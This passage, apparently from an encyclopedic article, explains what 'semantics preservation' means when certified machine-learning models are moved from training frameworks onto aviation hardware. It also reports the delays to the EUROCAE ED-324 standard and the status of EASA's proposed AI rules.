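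*Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports that the draft's main objective for implementation is "semantics preservation" of the trained model on the final hardware. The paper addresses the steps between training and final implementation, in which one framework exports the description of the model and another imports it. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes an interim version of the process, in which developers refine the model into one or more "ML Model Item Descriptions" and then implement those descriptions on the target hardware.

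What "semantics preservation" requires depends on how much such a description specifies. If it contains only formulas over the real numbers, a floating-point implementation cannot match it exactly, so the developer needs a tolerance and evidence that the safety properties still hold within it. If it also specifies number formats and the order of operations, the developer can require bit-identical results, but must then control the compiler and processor closely enough to produce them. A real-valued proof with a deviation bound suits the first kind of description, and a proof about a fixed-order network or a kernel suits the second.

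The standard has taken longer than planned. The 2024 paper gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version, but EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from SAE International (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development.

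Regulation is at a similar stage. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.
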